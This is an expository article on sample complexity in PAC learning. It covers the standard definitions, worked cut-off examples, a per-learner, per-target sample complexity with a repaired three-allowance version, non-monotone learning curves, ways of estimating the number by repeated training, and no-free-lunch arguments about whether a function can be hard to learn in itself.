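# Sample complexity in PAC learning as a measure of how hard a function is to learn

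## Background: what it means to learn a function from examples

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for studying how a machine can learn a rule from examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. A learner receives correctly labeled examples and has to produce a function that labels new examples with few errors. The central quantity is the sample complexity, the smallest number of examples the learner needs to succeed reliably. Researchers often use this number to describe how hard a function is to learn, since one that takes a million examples seems harder than one that takes a hundred.

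### The parts of a learning problem

A learning problem starts with a set of possible inputs and a set of possible labels. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) use the example of deciding whether a man is of medium build. Each input is a man's weight and height, and each label is positive or negative. The target function g gives the correct label for every input. In this example, g is positive for men who weigh between 150 and 185 pounds and stand between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner has only a list of men with their measurements and labels, not those four limits.

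Some inputs are more common than others, and the data distribution D gives the probability of each. The training sample S consists of m inputs drawn independently from D, each labelled by g. The theory assumes nothing about the shape of D, so height and weight may be related in any way. It does assume that D stays the same between training and testing, so it doesn't guarantee that a function learned from jockeys will be accurate on basketball players.

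The learner, written A, is a rule that turns any sample into a predicting function, A(S). Its error is the probability that this function gives the wrong label to a new input from D:

error of A(S) = P[A(S)(x) ≠ g(x)], for x drawn from D.

This is different from the training error, the share of wrong labels on the sample itself. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a function that memorises the sample, repeating the recorded label for any input in it and answering "negative" for everything else. The training error is zero. But if the inputs are points spread evenly over a square, and half of them are positive, a new point almost never coincides with an old one, so the true error is one half however many examples the sample contains.

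### Why the guarantee needs two allowances

No finite sample can guarantee a perfect result, and the first reason is that rare inputs may never turn up. As Kanade points out in *Computational Learning Theory*, two possible targets can agree everywhere except on a single input, and D may hardly ever produce that input. If its probability is one in a thousand, a sample of 100 examples misses it about 90 per cent of the time, and the learner then can't tell the two targets apart. The error parameter ε, which is the largest acceptable error on new inputs, allows for mistakes on sufficiently rare inputs.

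The second reason is bad luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a visitor to an island who has to learn which papayas are tasty. If 70 per cent of them are, a visitor who tries ten has a 0.3 to the tenth power chance, about six in a million, of finding none tasty. After such a sample, a sensible learner may conclude that no papaya is worth eating. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance of drawing a sample that leads to an error above ε.

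ε limits the share of new inputs on which the learned function may be wrong, and δ limits the share of possible training samples for which the learner may exceed that error. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of samples must lead to a function that is wrong on no more than 5 per cent of new inputs. For the remaining samples, at most 1 per cent, there is no guarantee, and the function may be wrong on nearly every input.

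### Valiant's definition

In its modern form, the definition applies to a class of functions and not to a single one. A class is PAC learnable if there is one learner A, and one sample size m(ε, δ) for each choice of the two allowances, such that:

- for every target g in the class,
- for every distribution D over the inputs, and
- for every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

A, on m(ε, δ) or more examples, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a function whose error is at most ε.

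We choose the learner before the target, so the same rule has to work for every target in the class. If we could choose the learner after the target, the definition would be trivial, because a rule that ignores the sample and always outputs g "learns" g from no examples. The sample size depends only on ε and δ, so it has to be large enough for the worst-case combination of target and distribution.

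Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave the original, slightly different definition, for logical formulas over true-or-false variables. The learner could draw random positive examples and ask an oracle whether inputs of its own choosing were positive. Its output could misclassify some positive inputs but never a negative one. Valiant used a single parameter h, bounding both the error and the failure probability by 1/h, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Blumer and colleagues use two, as do the textbooks.

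Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, which means its number of steps may grow like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. He argues from cryptography that this is a strong restriction. A good cipher is easy to compute for anyone who has the key, but an eavesdropper with a large collection of messages and their encryptions cannot feasibly work out how to encrypt the next one. If such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but cannot be learned in practice.

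Many later authors treat the two requirements separately. Blumer and colleagues first ask how many examples are enough and then consider computing time, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term "PAC learning" even where they ignore running time. Sample complexity in this sense counts only examples, so it can be small even when the computation would never finish.

### A worked example: finding a cut-off

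Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the target function labels every number up to an unknown cut-off c positive and every larger number negative. A simple learner uses the largest positive example in the sample as its cut-off. If the positive examples are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.58, and the negative examples are 0.74 and 0.90, the learned cut-off is 0.58. If there are no positive examples, the learner labels everything negative.

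Every positive example lies at or below c, so the learned cut-off is never too high. The only mistakes are on inputs in the gap between the learned cut-off and c, so the error is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in this gap.

How many examples keep the gap small? Assume for now that no single point has a probability of its own, and mark the point r below c for which the inputs between r and c have total probability exactly ε. (If all the positive inputs together have probability below ε, there is no such point, but then the error cannot exceed ε anyway.) One example between r and c is enough for success: it is positive, so the learned cut-off is at least r and the gap has probability at most ε. Failure therefore happens only if all m examples miss this stretch. A single example misses it with probability 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so they all miss it with probability

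(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

The inequality holds because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives ln(100)/0.05 ≈ 92.1, so 93 examples suffice. Solving 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.01 directly, without the exponential approximation, gives m = 90, three fewer than the simpler formula.

The bound is more sensitive to ε than to δ. Halving ε to 0.025 doubles the bound to 185 examples. Reducing δ tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises it only to 139, because the bound depends on δ logarithmically.

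The result does not depend on c or the shape of D, so the class of cut-offs is PAC learnable even though it is infinite. Zhang (2019), in the lecture notes *CSC 665*, extends the proof to distributions in which single points have positive probability. Not every infinite class is learnable; whether one is depends on its VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is.

The formula depends on the learner. Schapire and Lai (2014), in *COS 511*, analyse the mirror image of this problem and let the learner choose any cut-off that agrees with the sample. The learned cut-off can now be too high or too low, and each kind of failure has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the bound becomes ln(2/δ)/ε, or 106 examples. That is enough for every learner of this type, but a particular one may need far fewer. For example, if D is uniform, c is 0.5, and the learner puts its cut-off halfway between the largest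 positive and the smallest negative example, errors on the two sides partly cancel. The failure probability is then very nearly (1 − 2ε)ᵐ, and 44 examples are enough.

### When the class does not contain the target

The cut-off example assumes that the target is a cut-off. Learning theorists call this the realizable case, in which some function in the class has zero error. This assumption often fails in practice, either because no function in the class matches the true rule or because the inputs don't determine the label, as when two papayas of the same colour and softness taste different.

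The agnostic case drops the assumption that some function in the class has zero error. Instead, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error must be no more than ε above that of the best function in the class. If the best cut-off is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and ε is 0.05, an error of up to 15 per cent counts as success.

A learner that does well in the realizable case can do very badly in the agnostic one. Let D be uniform on [0,1], and let the target be positive up to 0.3 and again between 0.90 and 0.92. The best cut-off is 0.3, with an error of 0.02. But the learner that uses the largest positive example as its cut-off will choose a value of at least 0.90 if any example lands in the second interval, which happens in about 85 per cent of samples of size 93. Its error is then at least 0.6. A learner that picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes on the sample is much less sensitive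 to a few stray positives.

Agnostic guarantees also tend to require more data. For a class with finitely many functions, the standard upper bounds in Zhang grow in proportion to 1/ε in the realizable case and 1/ε² in the agnostic case. At ε = 0.05 these factors are 20 and 400.

### Growth notation

Results about sample complexity often leave out constant factors and state only how fast a number grows. The usual notation follows Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*. For positive quantities T(n) and f(n):

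- T(n) is O(f(n)) if, for some positive constant C, T(n) is at most C·f(n) for all large n.
- T(n) is Ω(f(n)) if, for some positive constant C, T(n) is at least C·f(n) for all large n.
- T(n) is Θ(f(n)) if both hold, possibly with different constants.

Knuth reads O, Ω and Θ as "order at most", "order at least" and "order exactly". He wrote partly because people kept using O for lower bounds, for example when they rejected a sorting method because its running time was O(n²). This doesn't justify rejecting the method, since O(n²) only means that the time grows no faster than n². In learning theory, a sufficient number of examples gives an upper bound, written with O, and a necessary number gives a lower bound, written with Ω. The definitions also apply to ε, where the behaviour of interest is near zero rather than at large values. At a fixed δ, the learner that takes the largest positive example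 needs Θ(1/ε) examples.

The notation is most useful when the growth rates are far apart. Kanade discusses formulas made of three AND-clauses joined by OR, over n true-or-false variables. With unlimited computing power and a fixed δ, O(n/ε) examples are enough to learn one. But finding a formula of this form that fits the data is NP-complete, and most computer scientists expect such problems to have no polynomial-time method. A fast learner can output a different kind of formula instead, but its sample bound grows like n³/ε. At n = 100 the two growth rates differ by a factor of 10,000, so the known way to save computing time here uses many more examples.

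For problems of a fixed size, the constants can matter more than the growth rate. To learn "medium build", Blumer and colleagues use the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle can fall short of the true one on any of its four sides, so they allow each side a strip of probability ε/4, which gives a bound of (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 480 examples, compared with 93 for the cut-off, although both bounds are Θ(1/ε) at a fixed δ.

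### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with adjustable weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections, and it defines a hypothesis class, which consists of all the functions the network can compute with some setting of the weights. The standard way to choose the weights is gradient descent. It starts from initial weights, often random ones, and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the mismatch between the network's outputs and the training labels. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step. In PAC terms, the learner A is the architecture together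 with the training method.

A network may be able to represent a function that training fails to find. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, assigns the study of what networks can represent to approximation theory and the study of what training finds to optimization theory. A parity function, for example, indicates whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), standard networks of size proportional to the string's length n can represent parity, but the class of ReLU networks of width O(n) contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps. This result covers gradient descent on the full training set, not the stochastic version, and it concerns the worst target in the class; most of the others may be easy. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between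 Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) cites highly specialised network architectures that do learn parities efficiently by simulating Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations.

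## The sample complexity of one learner on one target

Standard PAC learning gives one sample size for a whole class of functions, but comparing two particular functions requires a number for each. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed such a number in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, which studies why some network architectures learn a reasoning task from fewer examples than others. They call a function simple if its sample complexity is low.

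### The definition, symbol by symbol

Let f be the function that the learner A produces from M examples. In Xu and colleagues' definition, g is (M, ε, δ)-learnable with A if

P[‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε] > 1 − δ, for x drawn from D.

The double bars denote the distance between two outputs, which may be numbers or lists of numbers. The sample complexity C_A(g, ε, δ) is the smallest M for which g is (M, ε, δ)-learnable with A. Changing a neural network's architecture or training method gives a new learner, which may have a different sample complexity.

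C_A fixes the distribution and the target, unlike the textbook definition, which *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) restates for the agnostic case.

The learner that uses the largest positive example as its cut-off shows the difference. Let D be uniform on [0,1], with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If the true cut-off is 0.5, the learner needs 90 examples. If the true cut-off is 0.03, it needs none: without positive examples it labels everything negative, which is wrong on only 3 per cent of inputs. No cut-off and no distribution requires more than 90, so 90 is this learner's worst case. The class sample complexity is the smallest worst case that any learner can achieve:

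min over A of (max over g and D of C_A(g, ε, δ)).

### Wrong inputs and failed runs

The training sample, the new input and some choices made during training, such as a network's initial weights, are all random. In the standard definition, ε limits the error over inputs, and δ limits the probability of drawing a sample that leads to a larger error. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the probability ranges over the input x alone, so ε limits how far a prediction may be from the correct output, and δ is the share of inputs on which it may be further off. The formula doesn't limit the probability that an unlucky sample leads to a bad result.

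When yes-or-no labels are coded as 0 and 1, the choice of ε hardly matters. A wrong label is always exactly 1 away from the right one, so ε = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 impose the same requirement.

The proofs in the same paper use δ in the usual way, as the chance that a training run fails. To extend a bound from single numbers to lists of k numbers, Xu and colleagues argue that if the learner fails to learn each component with probability at most δ₀, it fails on at least one with probability at most kδ₀. Li and Littman (2021), in *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment*, apply the framework to planning problems and repeat the formula with the probability still taken over test inputs.

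The two readings of δ can give very different growth rates. For the cut-off learner with a true cut-off of 0.5 and uniform D, the average error after M examples is very nearly 1/(M + 1). If δ is the average share of wrongly labelled inputs, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of examples needed from 99 to 999. If δ is the chance of a bad sample and ε stays at 0.05, the same reduction raises the number only from 90 to 135.

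Completing the formula by letting the probability range over samples and inputs together would average two kinds of failure into one figure. A learner that is wrong on the same 10 per cent of inputs in every run would get the same figure, 10 per cent, as a learner that is perfect in 90 per cent of runs and wrong on every input in the rest.

| | Always wrong on 10% of inputs | Wrong everywhere in 10% of runs |
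|---|---|---|
| Average over runs and inputs | 10% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Requirement ε = 0.10, δ = 0.05 | met | not met |
| Requirement ε = 0.05, δ = 0.10 | not met | met |

If the second learner has a bad run, its owner can detect it with a single labelled test input and train again on a new sample. Retraining does not help the first learner, which makes the same mistakes every time.

### A definition with three allowances

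The repair is to give each allowance its own symbol. The output tolerance τ is the distance beyond which a prediction counts as wrong. The error of a function f is then

err_τ(f) = P[‖f(x) − g(x)‖ > τ], for x drawn from D.

The sample complexity C_A(g, ε, δ) is the smallest M such that, for every sample size m from M on,

P[err_τ(A(S)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here S is a random sample of m examples, and the probability is over both the sample and the random choices in training. If no M meets the condition, the sample complexity is infinite. The sample complexity also depends on τ and D, which the short notation omits. For yes-or-no labels, τ is 0 and err_τ is the ordinary error.

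Suppose a network is trained to estimate the road distance between two towns, with τ = 5 km, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. At least 95 per cent of training runs must produce a network that is within 5 km of the right answer for at least 98 per cent of pairs. For the other pairs, an estimate 6 km off counts the same as one 600 km off. The choice of τ can determine whether a learner succeeds at all. A learner whose estimates are always 6 km too long has infinite sample complexity at τ = 5 km but succeeds every time at τ = 7 km.

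### Dependence on the data distribution

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) includes the distribution as an argument of the sample complexity and drops it only where the context makes it clear. Xu and colleagues leave the distribution out of C_A, which makes it easy to read the number as a property of the target and the learner alone.

After 90 examples from the uniform distribution on [0,1], with a true cut-off of 0.5, the cut-off learner has an average error of about 1.1 per cent. If all new inputs then come from between 0.45 and 0.5, the average error of the same learned functions is about 22 per cent, because nearly all their mistakes lie in that narrow range. Training on 90 examples from the old distribution therefore doesn't give the same guarantee on the new one. The new distribution is no harder to learn from, since a learner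 that trains on it from the start also needs 90 examples.

Researchers who generate their own data also choose D, sometimes without much comment. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a network must find the lowest cost at which a game character can defeat a given monster, possibly by defeating weaker ones on the way. To remove trivial questions, they kept only games whose lowest-cost path had a length of three to seven, with each length equally common. Their graph neural network, which applies a small network to pairs of objects in repeated rounds, reached 94 per cent test accuracy with four rounds. That figure applies to games with ten monsters and paths of those lengths, and doesn't show how the network would do with fifty monsters.

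In another task, Xu and colleagues give the network six whole numbers between −200 and 200, and it has to decide whether some of them add up to zero. They balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes". If one instead draws the numbers at random and keeps every case, at most about 12.5 per cent of the answers are "yes", a bound that comes from adding up the probabilities for all 63 possible selections. A function that always answers "no" is therefore wrong at most about 12.5 per cent of the time on the random data, compared with 50 per cent on the balanced data. A learner can therefore reach ε = 0.15 without any examples on the random data, but has to learn something about the target to reach it on the balanced data.

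### When more data makes a learner worse

Xu and colleagues take the smallest sample size M that meets the requirement, while the repaired definition takes the smallest M for which every larger sample size also meets it. The two definitions give the same M if more data never makes the learner worse, but some learners do get worse with more data, even when every label is correct.

Suppose the inputs are four towns, one at the centre of an equilateral triangle and three at its corners. The target labels the central town positive and the outer towns negative. The distribution D gives the central town probability 0.1 and each outer town 0.3. The learner is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every town the label of the closest town in the sample.

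With one example, the learner gives all four towns the same label. That example is usually an outer town, so the learner labels every town negative and is wrong only about the centre. With two examples, the sample is more likely to include the centre. When it does, the learner gives a positive label to every outer town missing from the sample, because each outer town is closer to the centre than to the other outer towns. The average error rises from 18 per cent with one example to 19.8 per cent with two, then falls to 18.7 per cent with three and 16.5 per cent with four.

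Set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. A single example meets the requirement, because 90 per cent of samples of size one lead to an error of exactly 0.1. With two examples the failure probability is 19 per cent, which is too high. It peaks at 28 per cent with four examples and stays below 10 per cent only with nine or more. The sample complexity is therefore 1 by the "smallest M" definition and 9 by the repaired one.

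Researchers have long known that nearest neighbour can get worse in this way. Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, cites a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi for a distribution on which the rule has a lower average error with one example than with two. More recently, Li and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis class is finite, deterministic learners that minimise training error are monotone, meaning that their average error never rises with more data. The four-town example counts against this, because the nearest-neighbour rule always fits its training labels there and four towns can be labelled in only 16 ways, yet the rule's average error rises. Their proof does establish that the theoretical upper bound on the error keeps falling, but the error itself can rise and fall beneath that bound.

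Much larger rises occur when the labels are noisy. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studies a target that is a weighted sum of d = 1,000 input numbers, with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 added to each label. The learner is gradient descent, starting from zero weights and running until it fits the data as well as it can. If the true weights have total squared size 1, the average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

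(1 − m/d) + σ²·m/(d − m) for m < d, and σ²·d/(m − d) for m > d.

This gives 0.51 at 500 examples, 0.19 at 900, 1.00 at 990, and 0.10 at 1,100. The first term falls because more examples reveal more of the true weights. The second term grows without limit as m approaches d. With exactly 1,000 examples, only one set of weights reproduces all the noisy labels, and it usually contains very large values. The average is at or below 0.2 from 863 to 927 examples, then rises above 0.2, and is at or below it again from 1,050 examples onward.

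In this model the peak disappears if σ = 0. But Nakkiran points out that a linear learner can get worse for reasons other than noise when the true function isn't linear.

Neural networks can show the same pattern, which researchers call double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again. In *Deep Double Descent*, Yang, Barak and colleagues found settings in which even quadrupling the training examples hurt test performance. A 2019 blog post of the same title illustrates the mechanism with translation networks trained without added label noise. The error tends to peak when a network is just large enough to fit its training set. More examples generally lower the error, but they also move this peak towards larger networks, so a network of fixed size may end up on it.

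How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is no longer expected with early stopping, where training ends before the network fits its data completely, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how large language models improve with scale. For smaller problems, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, systematically collected learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples, on 265 datasets. About 14 per cent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, ranging from 1.5 per cent for decision trees to 27.9 per cent for multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks. These figures include curves that always fall but don't show diminishing returns, so the share on which more data hurts may be lower.

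Yan and colleagues distinguish peaking, where the error rises and later falls, from dipping, where it rises and never comes back down. Peaking makes the repaired sample complexity larger than the smallest successful M. Dipping can make it infinite, even though some moderate sample size works well.

*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) proved that any classification learner can be turned into one whose average error never rises as the sample grows. The method runs the original learner on longer and longer initial parts of the sample and uses other examples to decide whether to replace the current function with a newer one. It also adds noise to the predictions and reduces it as the sample grows, so that the drop in noise offsets the occasional bad replacement. The new learner can need more data than the original. Its error on m examples is guaranteed to be at most the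 original learner's error on some number of examples between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m / m).

Even this doesn't make the two definitions of sample complexity agree, because the success rate can fall while the average error also falls. Suppose a learner has an error of 0.04 in 95 per cent of runs and an error of 1 in the rest, and with one more example it has an error of 0.06 in every run. The average error falls from 0.088 to 0.06, but the success rate at ε = 0.05 falls from 95 per cent to zero.

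### Bounds on the expected error

Some papers define sample complexity directly in terms of this average. Lahoti and colleagues define it as the smallest number of examples for which the expected loss, averaged over the training data and the learner's random choices, is at most δ. Their δ therefore limits the average loss, not the probability of failure. The two learners in the table above, one wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and the other wrong in 10 per cent of runs, are again identical by this measure.

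Markov's inequality converts a bound on expected error into a PAC guarantee. If the error exceeds ε in more than a fraction δ of runs, those runs alone contribute more than εδ to the average. An expected error of at most εδ therefore meets the requirement. With an output tolerance τ, the same argument shows that an expected squared distance from the target of at most τ²εδ is enough.

Using Markov's inequality to turn a bound on expected error into a high-probability guarantee is valid, but often requires more examples than necessary. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the expected error must be at most εδ = 0.0005. The cut-off learner with a true cut-off of 0.5 reaches this at 1,999 examples, although 90 are enough for the guarantee. *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds* (Mey, 2020) explains that theorists generally expect a dependence on ln(1/δ),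 whereas Markov's inequality gives 1/δ. Converting a high-probability guarantee into a bound on expected error loses less here. If the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ and never exceeds 1, its average is at most ε + (1 − ε)δ, or 0.0595 in this example.

For some learners, Markov's inequality gives the right order of magnitude for the probability of a large error. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) study a family of learners whose average error is of the best possible order, and construct one whose errors are concentrated on rare samples. In their simplest case, the inputs are 2n equally likely points and the target is zero everywhere. At least one in every 2n + 1 possible samples of n distinct points leads to an error of one half, but these samples are so rare that they barely affect the average.

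A standard remedy is to train several times on separate samples and keep the best result. If the expected error is at most ε/2, each run has an error above ε with probability at most one half, so seven independent runs all fail with probability at most 1/128, which is below 0.01. With the cut-off learner, this takes seven samples of 39 examples, or 273 in all, plus more labelled examples to pick out a good run, which is still far fewer than 1,999. But the combined procedure is a new learner, so its sample complexity isn't that of the original.

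### Estimating the number by repeated training

For a real network there is rarely a formula, so researchers have to measure C_A by experiment:

1. Fix D, τ, ε, δ and every detail of the learner, including how it chooses settings such as the learning rate.
2. Choose a range of sample sizes, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000.
3. At each size, draw a new training sample and new initial weights, train the network, and measure its error on separate test inputs from D.
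4. Count the run as a success if the error is at most ε, and repeat.

The number of repetitions needed depends on δ. If the true failure probability is above 0.05, the chance of seeing no failure in R independent runs is below 0.95ᴿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at R = 59. So 59 runs without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most δ = 0.05. For δ = 0.01, it takes 299 runs without a failure. An experimenter who decides in advance to tolerate one failure at δ = 0.05 needs 93 runs.

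Fewer runs give much weaker evidence. Five runs without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 0.45. Showing that a sample size is too small takes several failures. In 59 runs, seven or more failures show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is above 0.05, while one to six leave the question open.

Testing many sample sizes and reporting the smallest one that passes gives more chances to pass by luck. Yan and colleagues face a similar problem when they search a learning curve for rises, and they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of comparisons. For ten sample sizes, this raises the requirement from 59 clean runs to 104 at each size. Alternatively, one can start at the largest size and work down, stopping at the first one that doesn't pass. This needs no correction and suits a definition that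 also requires success at every larger size, but it gives no direct evidence about sizes between those tested or above the largest.

The test set also adds uncertainty. With 6,000 test inputs, the number Xu and colleagues used for the monster game, a true error of 5 per cent gives measured errors that typically vary by about 0.3 percentage points. If a run counts as a success only when its measured error is below about 4.2 per cent, a run with a true error of 5 per cent or more is unlikely to pass.

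Runs also have to be independent, which is difficult with a fixed dataset. Yan and colleagues make 25 splits of each dataset. Even if the splits were independent, 25 runs without a failure would rule out only failure probabilities above 11 per cent. Because the splits share data, the evidence is weaker than that. If every run uses the whole dataset, only the initial weights and other random choices in training vary, so the experiment does not test the effect of unlucky samples. With computer-generated tasks, experimenters can avoid these problems by generating a new sample for every run.

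Most published learning curves show something more modest than sample complexity. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on parts of the monster-game data and plotted test accuracy against training-set size. Between 40,000 and 80,000 examples, accuracy rose by 23 per cent for the graph neural network with four rounds and by 0.2 per cent for Deep Sets, an architecture that processes each object separately before adding up the results. This is good evidence that the first network makes better use of additional data on this task. But a curve of accuracies doesn't give a failure probability, so we can't use it to find C_A at a chosen δ. The training-set sizes also leave out the 6,000 labelled validation examples used to select each network's settings. A full count would include them, because that selection is part of the learner.

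## Can a target be hard in itself?

Measuring C_A starts with fixing the learner, yet people often call a function hard to learn without naming one, as if the number of examples belonged to the function alone. A short argument suggests that it can't:

1. For every target, some learner needs no examples.
2. For every learner, some target defeats it, unless the sample is at least half as large as the whole set of possible inputs.
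3. So no ranking of targets by sample complexity holds for all learners, and no learner does well enough everywhere to serve as the standard.

### A learner that already has the answer

The first premise holds because a learner A can ignore its sample and always output g, which gives C_A(g, ε, δ) = 0 for every ε, δ and distribution. If another target h differs from g on more than a fraction ε of inputs, A never succeeds on h, so its sample complexity for h is infinite.

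Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, all equally likely. One target copies the first bit. The other is a table of 1,048,576 labels, one for each string, filled in by coin tosses. A learner that always outputs the first bit needs no examples to learn the first target, but it can never learn the second, because the two targets disagree on about half the inputs. A learner that always outputs the table has the opposite results. So no ranking of the two targets by difficulty holds for every learner.

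The best learner for a single target always needs zero examples. Measuring each target by its own best learner, as class sample complexity does for a class, would therefore rate all targets as equally hard.

### No free lunch

No single learner does well on every target, by the no-free-lunch theorem, so there is no such learner whose ranking of targets could serve as the standard. The version of the theorem given here is from *Understanding Machine Learning*. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checkable version of its proof.

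Let A be any learner for yes-or-no labels, and let m be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then for some target g and distribution D, the error of A(S) is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over samples S of size m. So C_A(g, 1/8, δ) is larger than m for every δ below 1/7.

To prove it, choose 2m inputs and let D make them equally likely. There are 2^(2m) ways to label them, and each is a possible target. A sample of m examples leaves at least m of the inputs unseen. Take one unseen input v, and pair off the targets so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both targets in a pair produce the same labelled sample, so the learner outputs the same function for both, and that function is right at v for exactly one of them. Averaged over all targets, the learner is therefore wrong at v half the time. The same is true of every unseen input, and at least half the inputs are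 unseen, so the average error over all targets is at least 1/4. At least one target must therefore have an error of at least 1/4 when averaged over samples.

The last step turns this average into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error for this target exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 in the runs where it exceeds 1/8 and at most 1/8 in the others, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

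With small samples, the error is worse than these constants suggest. A sample of 10,000 strings of 20 bits misses about 99 per cent of the strings, so the average error over all targets is about 49.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* states the general result that, for any learner and any sample size, there is a noise-free problem on which the learner's expected error is arbitrarily close to one half.

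The target on which a learner fails can change with the sample size. A learner that memorises its sample and answers "negative" elsewhere reduces its error on any target over the 20-bit strings to 5 per cent after about 3.1 million examples. Every target therefore has a finite sample complexity for this learner, but that complexity can be three times the number of inputs.

The theorem also treats a learner as a function of the sample alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that many standard methods also take a hypothesis class, which expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. For such a method, the theorem shows that no one class works for every problem. It does not show whether the method makes good use of the class it is given, which is what most guarantees in learning theory address.

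### Excluding learners built around the answer

Excluding learners that ignore their data, on the grounds that they aren't learning, changes little. A learner that chooses between g and the exact opposite of g does use its data, and a single example is enough to determine which of the two is right, so g has a sample complexity of 1. One can keep adding candidates, and there is no clear point at which the learner stops being "built around the answer".

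Two learners can also rank the same targets in opposite orders when neither learner was designed for either target. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and one target is positive on 10 of them and the other on 990. A learner that memorises its sample and answers "negative" elsewhere needs no examples for the first target at ε = 0.05, because its error starts at 1 per cent. For the second target, it needs about 3,000 examples to bring its average error down to 5 per cent. A learner that memorises its sample and answers "positive" elsewhere needs about 3,000 examples for the first target and none for the second.

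We could exclude both learners by requiring learners to treat positive and negative labels equally. Symmetry conditions like this can support real comparisons between targets, but only for learners that have the symmetry.

### Requiring success on a whole class

Valiant's definition deals with the data-ignoring learner in another way, by requiring one learner to succeed on every target in a class. The resulting sample complexity describes the class, but a target belongs to many classes and doesn't determine which one to use. For example, the function that copies the first of 20 bits belongs to the class that contains only itself, which needs no examples. It also belongs to the class of all functions on 20-bit strings, which needs more than 524,287 examples at ε = δ = 0.05, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

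Nonuniform learnability requires one learner for the whole class but lets the sufficient sample size m(ε, δ, g) depend on the target g, though not on the distribution. When the labels contain no noise, the smallest sufficient sample size for a given learner A is the largest value of C_A(g, ε, δ) over all distributions.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) illustrates this with polynomial curves that separate positive points from negative ones in a square. The class of all such curves, of every degree, is too rich to be PAC learnable, but the curves of any one degree are learnable. A learner can therefore choose the curve that minimizes the training error plus a penalty that grows with the degree. It then has a guarantee for every curve, and that guarantee requires fewer examples for a straight line than for a curve of degree 50.

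A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when we can divide it into a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension. The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs can't be divided this way, so every learner has at least one target for which no single sample size is enough for every distribution. This is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem, in which the target can change with the sample size.

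*Understanding Machine Learning* objects that nonuniform learnability doesn't tell us in advance how much data to collect, because the amount depends on a target we don't know. This matters less if we already know the target and want to measure its difficulty. The bigger problem then is that the user chooses how to divide the class into a sequence of subclasses. Putting a single curve of degree 50 first, in a subclass of its own, gives it one of the smallest sample sizes.

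### Weighting targets by a prior

The no-free-lunch proof gives every possible target the same weight, and almost all of those targets look like tables of coin tosses, which researchers rarely want to learn. They could instead give each target a prior probability and judge learners against the one with the lowest average error under that prior. Some learners do better than others on unseen inputs when the weights are unequal, whereas all learners tie under equal weights.

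This does produce a ranking, and if the prior reflects how often various targets come up in some field, the ranking contains real information about that field. But a target can then be easy just because the prior favours it, and a different prior may reverse the order. A defender of hardness "in itself" needs a way to choose the weights that depends on the targets alone, and the length of a target's description seems to offer one.

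### The Occam bound

Suppose a language describes functions with strings of bits, and no description is the beginning of another. The learner outputs the function with the shortest description among those that agree with every training label. Let L be the length in bits of the target's shortest description.

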